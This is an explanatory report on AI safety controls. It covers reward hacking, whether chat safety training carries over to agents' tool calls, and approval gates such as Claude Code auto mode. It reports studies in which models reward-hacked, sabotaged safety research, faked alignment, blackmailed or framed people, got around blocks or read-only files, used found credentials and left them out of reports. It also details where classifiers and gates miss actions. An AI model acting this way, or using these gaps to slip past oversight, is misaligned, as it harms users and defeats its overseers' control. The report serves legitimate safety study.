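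When one loophole is closed, those that remain matter only if the model uses them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 9 of 112 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE accepted a wrong solution from a model that was trying to find one. But only 12 of the 1,344 passing results checked on the benchmark's public leaderboard were wrong. Once a model has finished training, closing one loophole may therefore shift little hacking to the others. Unused loopholes are more dangerous during training, because selection for high reward can make a rare hack common.

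Closing several loopholes at once leaves a model fewer others to exploit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach. Beam's developers scored the model's code in a separate environment, removed files that might reveal the solution, and gave no reward to solutions that a judge identified as hacks. If one of these defenses has a weakness, another may still keep the model from being rewarded for exploiting it.

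*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a training method that limits changes in how a model processes the task description but leaves its answers unrestricted. Hacking stayed below 3% in three tasks where standard training produced rates of up to 100%, and accuracy was as good or better. Because the method doesn't target a particular loophole, it puts less pressure on the model to switch to another. Three tasks are too few to know whether these results hold more widely.

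For the database cleanup, these results suggest that a penalty on forbidden commands is safest when the agent can usually finish the job honestly. The penalty should also cover edits to the maintenance script and the program that counts duplicates. The company should measure the result with a check that isn't used in training. A second language-model judge may not be independent enough, since judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training also lost accuracy. A direct comparison of the final database with a correctly cleaned copy would be much harder to fool.

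## Does safety training on text carry over to tool calls?

Safety training on written answers carries over to tool calls in some models, but only partly or not at all in others. A model may refuse a harmful request in writing and still make the tool call that carries it out. In several experiments, though, training on text alone made harmful tool calls much rarer. Few results suggest that such training makes actions worse, as it would if it pushed misbehavior from text into tool calls.

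Developers teach a model to refuse mainly by training it on conversations where the right response to a harmful request is a written refusal. An agent does most of its harm through tool calls, which the harness runs regardless of the text around them. If those conversations contain no tools, they don't directly teach the model to withhold a call. In the database cleanup, the agent could write that it has no permission to delete active accounts and, in the same turn, call the tool that deletes them.

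When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training environments for harmlessness were chats without tools, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* suggests that tools may also add pressure to finish the task. In that study, prompts that models fully refused in a text-only setting led to violations once tools were available.

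### Refusals alongside tool calls

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, by asking them for data they had no permission to access. When the instructions told the models to check that each call was authorized, 219 runs, or about 5%, still combined a forbidden tool call with a refusal in the final answer. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79.3% of the runs that ended in a refusal. In some of these runs, the model may have fetched the data, recognized the problem and then declined to pass it on.

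Cartagena and Teixeira also found no detectable drop in attempts when software blocked the forbidden calls, but their measure could hardly have shown one. A run counted as unsafe after a single forbidden attempt, and the model learned about the blocking only after that attempt.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied the decision to call a tool in seven small open models. Each model was given a web address, a tool for fetching pages and 296 harmful requests to fulfill using the pages. It had to decide whether to fetch a page before seeing its contents. The share of harmful requests for which a model fetched the page ranged from 7.8% to 89.9%. When asked for a harmless summary of the same page, every model fetched it at least 95% of the time.

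Of the models' 1,274 tool calls on harmful requests, 33.6% came with a refusal in the same turn. GPT-4o classified the text as a refusal only if it objected to the request as harmful, illegal or otherwise unacceptable. Calls without any text counted as having no refusal. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B, which made only 23 calls, to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

Fetching a page does no damage by itself, so this figure is less alarming than it would be for deletions or payments. But the models often used what they fetched, and on average across the models, 74.5% of the answers that followed a call were harmful.

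### Requests refused in chat but carried out with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared chat and tool use directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half benign. Each request came in three versions: an ordinary chat, a version with tools, and a version with tools and more pressure in the wording. They used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as requests for protected health information.

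The paper's main measure is the share of harmful requests refused in chat for which the same model made an unsafe call in the matching tool version. Requests the model accepted in chat don't count, so rarely refusing in chat doesn't in itself raise a model's score.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
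| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

A high refusal rate in chat did not reliably indicate safe behavior with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often, but Qwen's gap was more than twice as large as Llama's. Command R's low figure doesn't show that it chose its actions well, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

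These percentages can't be compared with the 33.6% that Nawal and colleagues found, because that figure is a share of calls, not of refusals. Gupta and colleagues also named specific tools in their tool prompts but not in their chat prompts, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the availability of tools. Instructions that stressed safety narrowed the gap from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

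In one transcript, a user asked Gemma to retrieve a privileged legal file. Gemma declined, offered to demonstrate how it would use the search tool, and wrote that it would not run the search. But its output contained a complete tool call requesting privileged content.

### Testing a weakened refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether a weaker internal refusal signal explains the gap. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful chat prompts and over benign ones, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction associated with refusal. The refusal signal is a prompt's position along that direction.

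The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, all but Llama. A weak signal also predicted unsafe calls in all five. Prompts that led to an unsafe call had a weaker signal than prompts that did not in 76% to 86% of comparisons.

To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it during tool use to its value in the matching chat. This prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other models. When it prevented an unsafe call, the model usually made no call at all, and at least 80% of the calls the models still made were unsafe. Making the signal even stronger blocked more unsafe calls but also blocked legitimate ones. In Qwen, the strongest setting that kept the output coherent cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, and tool use from 66% to 48% of benign requests.

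The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it chooses. Refusal in general might still explain more of the gap, since a model may represent it in ways that a single number does not capture. When the researchers removed the direction in Qwen and Gemma, these models also refused more harmful chat requests, so the direction does not simply turn refusal on and off.

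### Chat training after reward hacking

The studies described so far tested models after training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which experimented on training itself. They taught models ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or by training them on synthetic documents describing the cheats. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the cheats worked and earned rewards.

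The models learned to cheat, and they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior produces bad behavior much more widely.

MacDiarmid and colleagues next gave the models standard safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the reward hacking.

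Another remedy, inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to hack but is less likely to generalize from hacking to other misconduct, perhaps because the prompt breaks a link between the two that the model learned from its original training text.

Attempts to reproduce these results have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models reliably learned to hack in most settings, but wider misalignment varied greatly. In one test, a model could frame a colleague for a financial violation to expand its own role, and how often models did so ranged from 0% to 71% across runs that had learned to hack.

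*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Learning to hack made the model more misaligned, but inoculation prompts kept its scores close to those of models that had never hacked. The paper notes that Golechha and colleagues, by contrast, found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested how fully chat training can repair a misaligned model. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Misaligned answers to standard questions fell almost to zero. When the prompt asked for the answer as computer code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, which is still very low but about ten times the rate on standard questions. The experiment involved no tools, but it supports the idea that a repair can be weaker in settings that resemble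 the original bad training.

### Text training that also changed actions

Nawal and colleagues tested transfer directly by training their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool. They then repeated the web-page test with different harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests with a call, before → after | Benign requests with a call, after |
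|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100% |

The first three models made far fewer tool calls on harmful requests and kept using the tool for legitimate ones. This is a diffusion of benefits, since training on one kind of output improved another that it did not cover. Llama-3.2-3B improved but became somewhat less useful. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, so their lack of harmful calls doesn't show whether they could tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. The researchers trained each model only once with the same settings, and different settings might have prevented these failures.

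Kutasov and colleagues found stronger transfer in Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in three sets of fictional situations where it could use tools to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time overall, and the rate was still 15% after training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations.

Training on chats about other people's dilemmas worked much better. In these chats, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the assistant gave careful ethical advice. The assistant faced no dilemma itself and used no tools, but misbehavior in the tests still fell to about 1%. The model trained on these chats also did best on a broader automated audit, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass the three tests.

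The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why an action is right teaches more than showing the action alone. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the AI declined a temptation and reasoned about its values lowered misbehavior to about 3%, compared with 15% for examples that mostly showed it declining. The lack of explanation could also be why short refusals transferred unevenly in the smaller models, but Nawal and colleagues did not test refusals with fuller explanations.

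Adding tools to the training chats also made test results improve faster during training, by a small but significant amount. This happened even when the tools were useless for the request. A developer may therefore not need to write a new example for every harmful action an agent could take.

### Failed transfer and displacement

Most of the gaps between text and action look like residual misbehavior, which was there before the control and stayed where it was. *Mind the GAP* and *Behavior Beyond Text* tested models only after their safety training, so neither shows whether the training made harmful tool calls more or less common. MacDiarmid and colleagues compared misalignment before and after training. If at most 70% of it remained in agentic tests, even the chat training that fell short removed at least 30% there. If the training had displaced misbehavior into agentic tasks, the figure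 would have been above 100%.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that blackmail in Claude 4 came mostly from gaps in its safety training, rather than from training that accidentally encouraged it. They based this partly on an experiment in which a smaller model's misbehavior kept falling as it received more reinforcement learning. But that training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result is weaker evidence about training for coding and other skills.

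The rise in Qwen2.5-7B's calls from 69.6% to 99.0% after retraining probably reflects a general malfunction rather than displacement, because the retrained model produced repeated tool-call markers and called the tool on every benign request too.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws, hoping to inoculate it. The model then spoke favorably of hacking and defended that view when challenged. But the training made its later behavior worse. After the model learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents. Misbehavior did not fall correspondingly elsewhere, so this is better described as a remedy that backfired than as displacement. As with penalties on visible reasoning, what the model wrote was a misleading guide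 to how it would behave.

Inoculation can also move misbehavior between contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in the format used for those answers. Seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time without the inoculation prompt, but nearly 100% of the time with it. Similar prompts also triggered the behavior in some models. The experiment tested only written answers, so it doesn't show whether inoculation can move misbehavior into tool calls.

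Harm could also move in the opposite direction, from tool calls into text. In the original test by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers from memory in 64.5% of the cases where it made no call. Counting only the answers that followed a call would put its harm rate at 7.8%, but the total rate was 67.2%. No safety control had caused this, but training a model to make fewer calls could produce the same pattern. The fine-tuning results above count only calls, so they don't show whether some of the improved models answered more harmful requests from memory.

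## What happens when an agent's actions must be approved before they run?

An approval gate can stop only the actions that reach it. In Anthropic's tests, an automated classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But outside researchers found that more than a third of the consequential actions in one set of tasks never reached the classifier. After a denial, some agents stop and report the problem. Others look for another way to finish the task, and while many of the alternatives they find are permitted, some are not.

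### From permission prompts to a classifier

In its original mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code runs a command or changes a file only after the user approves a prompt. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. People who face so many prompts stop reading them closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

Auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, a model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. New sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans began starting in this mode on August 14, 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

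The agent can read and search without the classifier's review because these actions change nothing. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, on the reasoning that people can inspect them later through version control, which records every change to a file. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and changes outside the project folder.

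Auto mode covers most of the acting stage but only part of the stage where an agent changes stored state. A separate program scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. The classifier does not check whether the final report is true.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs toward blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons at greater length and may then allow the action. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions, this second step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded what the user wanted, it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

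The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the agent can't influence its decision with a clever justification. But the classifier often can't check facts the agent has looked up, such as who owns a computing job the agent wants to cancel. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely related request from the user as permission.

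When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the run.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

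The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains the drop, although testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length.

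These data come from the product's developer. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a mistake would not have damaged their code or their employer's systems, so the result is better evidence about how people click through routine approvals than about how an engineer would protect a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

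The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But this was not an experiment, and people who used auto mode may have given their agents different work.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. The contrast suggests that people pay more attention to one plan than to dozens of separate commands. However, the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because they found something dangerous in it.

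### How users loosened the gate

Many users found ways to answer fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command, and another 43% whose rules were broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

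This is the human adaptation described earlier, and it reduces coverage. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in sessions with a check, but a quarter of sessions have no check, they would catch only about 10% overall, assuming dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions.

These settings are a failure of the gate itself, not displacement. Anthropic's figures don't show whether the prompts also caused harm elsewhere.

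Auto mode restores some restrictions by ignoring rules that would allow arbitrary commands, while keeping narrower rules. According to the handbook, a project's own settings file can't switch on auto mode or turn off approval. This is useful because the agent can edit many project files without review.

A gate that interrupts people less often also gives them less reason to avoid it. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers toward turning off the checks. But fewer interruptions also let agents do more. Anthropic reports that among business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If auto mode causes some of that increase, total harm will fall by less than harm per change.

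### Actions that never reached the classifier

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode from outside the company. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about routine maintenance: deleting old code branches, canceling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. In each task, the agent was allowed to change certain items but had to leave similar ones alone.

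The researchers varied how clearly the user identified those items. Some prompts named a single job, while others referred to a range of job numbers or only to some stale jobs that "could use attention." They also varied the stakes by placing some tasks in a test system and others in a live one. Fixed rules determined which items the agent was authorized to change, so the correct answer did not depend on how anyone read the prompt.

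Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93, or 36.8%, were file edits that never reached the classifier.

| Actions | Unsafe and allowed | Unsafe and blocked | Safe and allowed | Safe and blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier (160) | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| Not reviewed (93) | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81%. The classifier reviewed none of the file edits, so even a perfect one would have missed 51 of the unsafe actions, or 36%.

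When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it changed the project's records directly. It was not trying to evade the gate. Anthropic's reason for exempting these edits works well for source code, which people can usually restore. It works less well for a file that controls live jobs or storage, because the damage may occur before anyone reviews the changes. The maintenance script in the database cleanup presents the same problem.

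These unsafe edits look more like residual misbehavior than displacement. The agent edited the files because the command was missing, and it would probably have done so without a gate. When Ji and colleagues ran the same prompts with the gate off, the agent finished 29.7% of the tasks safely, compared with 32.8% in auto mode. The difference is about four tasks out of 128, which could easily be chance with one run per prompt. A test for displacement would compare the number of unsafe edits in the two conditions.

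The classifier also performed much worse on the actions it did review than it had in Anthropic's tests. The table shows how much its miss rate varied with the material.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of agents exceeding the user's wishes | 52 | 17% |
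| Unsafe actions on AmPermBench that reached the classifier | 91 | 70.3% |

The gap is probably due mainly to the difficulty of the cases, though the classifier may also have changed between these tests. A command that cancels a colleague's job looks just like one that cancels the user's own, and without the results of the agent's searches, the classifier often can't tell them apart. It also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed on AmPermBench, so making it stricter would have stopped even more legitimate work.

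AmPermBench was a stress test of a single model on artificial tasks, using auto mode as it stood in April 2026, so its 81% miss rate is not an estimate for everyday use. Another Claude model judged which actions were safe, and a human reviewer agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

### Judging a command by its effects

The text of a command may also not show what the command will do. For example, a standard command to clean and rebuild a program may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because files in the project determine what the command does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, therefore built Caper, a gate that runs each command first and then accepts or rejects its effects.

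Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network access. It then runs the agent's command and records which files changed, which protected information the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the agent continues from the changed workspace. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

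Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of programming requests that can easily lead to harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. They also wrote 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly destroyed a protected file. Each had a matching task with the same request and command but a safe tool.

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
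|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the approval step. This test ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the figures don't measure how auto mode performs with Anthropic's models.

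Observing effects mainly reduced false alarms. When the approving model read the conversation without a report of effects, 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of those tasks. Asking it to predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9% but left false alarms at 61.8%. Giving it the observed effects reduced false alarms to 1.0%, with harm at 7.8%. Fewer false alarms should give users less reason to relax the approval check.

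Letting the agent review its own changes afterward worked less well. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, shows an agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes. Agents undid something in 66 of the 102 hidden-harm tasks. Harm remained in 33 of the other 36. On SABER, undoing a change could not recall a password the agent had already sent.

Caper reviews only shell commands, so it has a gap similar to auto mode's. If an agent adds harmful code to a file, Caper can observe the effect only when the agent later runs that file. In the database cleanup, the company's server runs the maintenance script at night, so Caper would miss the deletion. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to delay the damage until after approval.

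### Permitted alternatives and forbidden ends

A blocked agent may have good reason to try something else. Suppose the gate refuses a command to delete old accounts in bulk. The agent could stop and report the refusal, ask the employee for approval, or check each account against the retention policy and propose a smaller deletion. It could also put the original deletion into the maintenance script. Only this last option defeats the purpose of the refusal, so a study that counts every new attempt as a workaround would fail to distinguish careful agents from harmful ones.

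In the hidden-harm tasks, blocking often led to a safe result. Agents completed 60.8% of these tasks safely with Caper, compared with 17.6% without an approval step. In one case, the user asked for a database update, but the command would also have deleted three tables. After Caper blocked it, the agent read the update script, backed up the database and ran only the part it needed.

Caper blocked the harmful command in 86 of the 102 tasks, and only eight of the 102 ended in harm. So agents could have reached the harm by another path in at most eight of the 86 blocked tasks, or about 9%. But the agents had no reason to destroy the protected files, since the user's request didn't require it. The low limit fits the earlier prediction that a gate displaces little misbehavior when it mostly catches mistakes.

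Agents have more reason to persist when a restriction blocks something they need. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 89 programming tasks under increasingly strict security settings. The strictest settings allowed connections only to approved websites, made most system folders read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so blocked actions looked like ordinary errors.

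On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1% under the strictest settings. Agents hardly ever gave up sooner, as the share of runs that failed unusually quickly rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Instead, more runs timed out or produced a wrong solution. Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked connections.

Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs of one model on two tasks where the typical cost had roughly tripled. Almost all the added cost came from building another route, such as assembling a tool from its source code when no ready-made copy was available. Most of these alternatives were permitted. Because the study measured success and cost rather than safety, it is strong evidence that blocked agents persist, but not that they misbehave.

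### Agents that stopped and agents that kept trying

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether three coding agents would cross explicit boundaries. The agents worked with a practice service behind a fixed filter that blocked and logged forbidden requests. Their own permission prompts were off. Agents attempted a forbidden request in only five of the 90 runs behind the filter. All five involved OpenCode, which was using a DeepSeek model, and the filter blocked every attempt.

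In 30 of the 90 runs, the service refused a request that the agent needed, and the documentation described an older route marked as forbidden. The agent stopped and reported the refusal in all 30, though in one it first tried the forbidden route. In a different task, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests, at least one of them with an administrator's credential it had found in a backup file. It then described the attempts in its report.

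The filter blocked particular requests, so some uses of credentials that the agent had found still got through. In one task without written rules, OpenCode sent a found credential to the service in all five runs. With a rule against this, the credential reached the service in none of five runs, though the filter had to block one attempt. Across the study, OpenCode's final reports omitted three of its nine successful uses of found credentials. A company that checked only the filter's log and the reports would have missed those three.

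The samples are small, and each combination of agent, task and instructions ran only once. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, agents with the written rules and agents with no instruction file always ran behind the filter when they used the service, so the experiment can't show whether the filter changed their behavior.

Other agents were less cautious about restrictions. *Door's locked, try the window* reports that three coding agents got around read-only files in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of file. This may be because a locked file can look like a technical fault, whereas Dhuri's documentation clearly marked the older route as forbidden. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

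Agents also look for other routes after ordinary failures. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user, who wanted to share the report but not publicly, what to do. This rerouting was not displacement, because the agent was working around a failed upload rather than a safety control. The gate could stop it because the new route also passed through the classifier.

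In August 2026, after the unauthorized access during security testing described earlier, Anthropic warned outside testers that agents often look for other ways to complete a task that can't be completed as intended. It asked them to confirm that every test is solvable. It also recommended telling an agent that it should not use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access. In the earlier incidents, the models had been told they had no access when they did, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

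Training can make this kind of persistence more dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks whose scoring had exploitable flaws. In later simulations, the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much in the company's cybersecurity simulations. This supports the earlier argument that selection can make rerouting more common.

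### Reasons and retries

The wording of a denial can affect what the agent does next. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks tool calls against formal rules, and tested it on simulated customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telephone company. The agents used five small or medium-sized Qwen models. When the gate blocked a call, some agents were told only that the call had not run, while others were also told which rule it broke and given a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

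| Result | Denial only | Denial with reason and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Actions later completed after meeting the requirement | 34 | 48 |

Agents that received a reason repeated blocked calls less often and completed 9.1% of the denied actions legitimately, compared with 5.5% for agents that received no reason. Most denied actions never went ahead in either group, which is often the right result because the rules prohibited many of them outright. A detailed reason could help an agent find a route that the gate doesn't cover, and counting blocked calls would not detect this.

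Retries create another risk because a persistent agent gets more than one chance. Suppose the classifier has an 11% chance of missing each attempt at the same harmful result, as in the tester study, and the agent tries up to three times before Claude Code turns to the user. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is then:

*1 − 0.89³ ≈ 30%*

This assumes that the attempts are independent. The real risk could be lower, because the classifier receives the earlier tool calls and may be more likely to flag a repeated attempt. It could be higher if the agent's later attempts look more harmless. Anthropic's classifier for test runs prevents retries by ending the task after the first flagged escape attempt, but a false alarm also ends the task.

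### Harm in the agent's replies

Sankar and colleagues also tested their gate against malicious instructions, some of which could cause harm through a tool call and others through the text of a reply. With the gate and its explanations, the success rate of attacks given directly to the agent fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the gate checked only tool calls, so it could not block harmful replies. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks whose harm was in the reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it.

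If the gate had pushed harm from tool calls into replies, attacks through replies should have succeeded more often with the gate. They succeeded less often, which could be a diffusion of benefits but could also mean that the agents got less done. In this test, the gate allowed almost no changes to stored data, and success on ordinary tasks across all domains fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. An agent that stops early has fewer chances to write something harmful. The remaining 30.2% success rate for attacks through replies looks mostly like residual misbehavior, since the rate was even higher without the gate.

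## How can displacement be told apart from misbehavior that was already there?

An AI developer can tell displacement from misbehavior that was already there by estimating how often an agent would have misbehaved at other stages without the check. Criminologists usually base that estimate on a comparison area that the intervention did not reach. Developers can get a better estimate by giving the same task to many copies of an agent and turning the check on for a random half. Several large data sets cover more than one stage of an agent's task, but none comes from an experiment that varied a single check and measured what changed at other stages.

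### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed a simple measure called the weighted displacement quotient. It uses counts of crime in three areas, before and after an intervention:

*(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)*

*A* is the count in the guarded area, *B* is the count in the area where displaced crime would probably appear, and *C* is the count in a comparison area. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. Dividing by *C* adjusts for trends that affect all three areas.

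If the intervention worked, the denominator is negative, so the quotient is negative when *B* rises relative to *C* and positive when *B* falls relative to *C*.

| Quotient | Meaning, if crime fell in the guarded area |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Diffusion of benefits, larger than the fall in the guarded area |
| Between 0 and 1 | Diffusion of benefits, smaller than the fall in the guarded area |
| 0 | No change in area *B* beyond the general trend |
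| Between −1 and 0 | Displacement that cancels part of the gain |
| Below −1 | Displacement larger than the gain |

The COPS Office's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide from the US Justice Department, includes an example from Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target neighborhood and from 178 to 157 in the area around it, while the comparison area had a small rise from 308 to 318. These counts give a quotient of about 0.26, so the surrounding area gained roughly a quarter as much as the neighborhood. (The guide prints 0.411, apparently because of an arithmetic error.)

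The same formula works for other types of displacement, so stages of a task can replace areas. Suppose the company adds an approval gate to its database cleanups, while another department runs similar cleanups without one. The counts below are invented. The third column shows how many violations the company would expect if its own had grown by 10%, as the other department's did.

| Violations | Before | After | Expected without the gate | Difference |
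|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting stage, gated department | 80 | 20 | 88 | −68 |
| Reporting stage, gated department | 40 | 55 | 44 | +11 |
| All stages, comparison department | 200 | 220 | – | – |

The quotient is:

*(55/220 − 40/200) / (20/220 − 80/200) = 0.05 / −0.309 ≈ −0.16*

So about a sixth of the gain was displaced. The last column gives the same result, since 11 divided by 68 is 16%. This quotient is the displaced share with its sign reversed, adjusted for the general trend. Without the adjustment, the company would divide the raw rise of 15 by the raw fall of 60 and get 25%.

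Of the 55 violations at the reporting stage, 44 are residual misbehavior that the company should have expected anyway. Across the two stages, the gate prevented a net 57 violations. It would still have increased total harm if each additional false report did more than about six times as much damage as a forbidden command.

### Errors in before-and-after comparisons

Better detection can distort the quotient, as in the earlier example of new logging. Suppose reviewers had caught 40 of 50 false reports before the gate and all 55 afterward. The true number would then have risen by 10%, the same as in the comparison department, and the displaced share would be zero.

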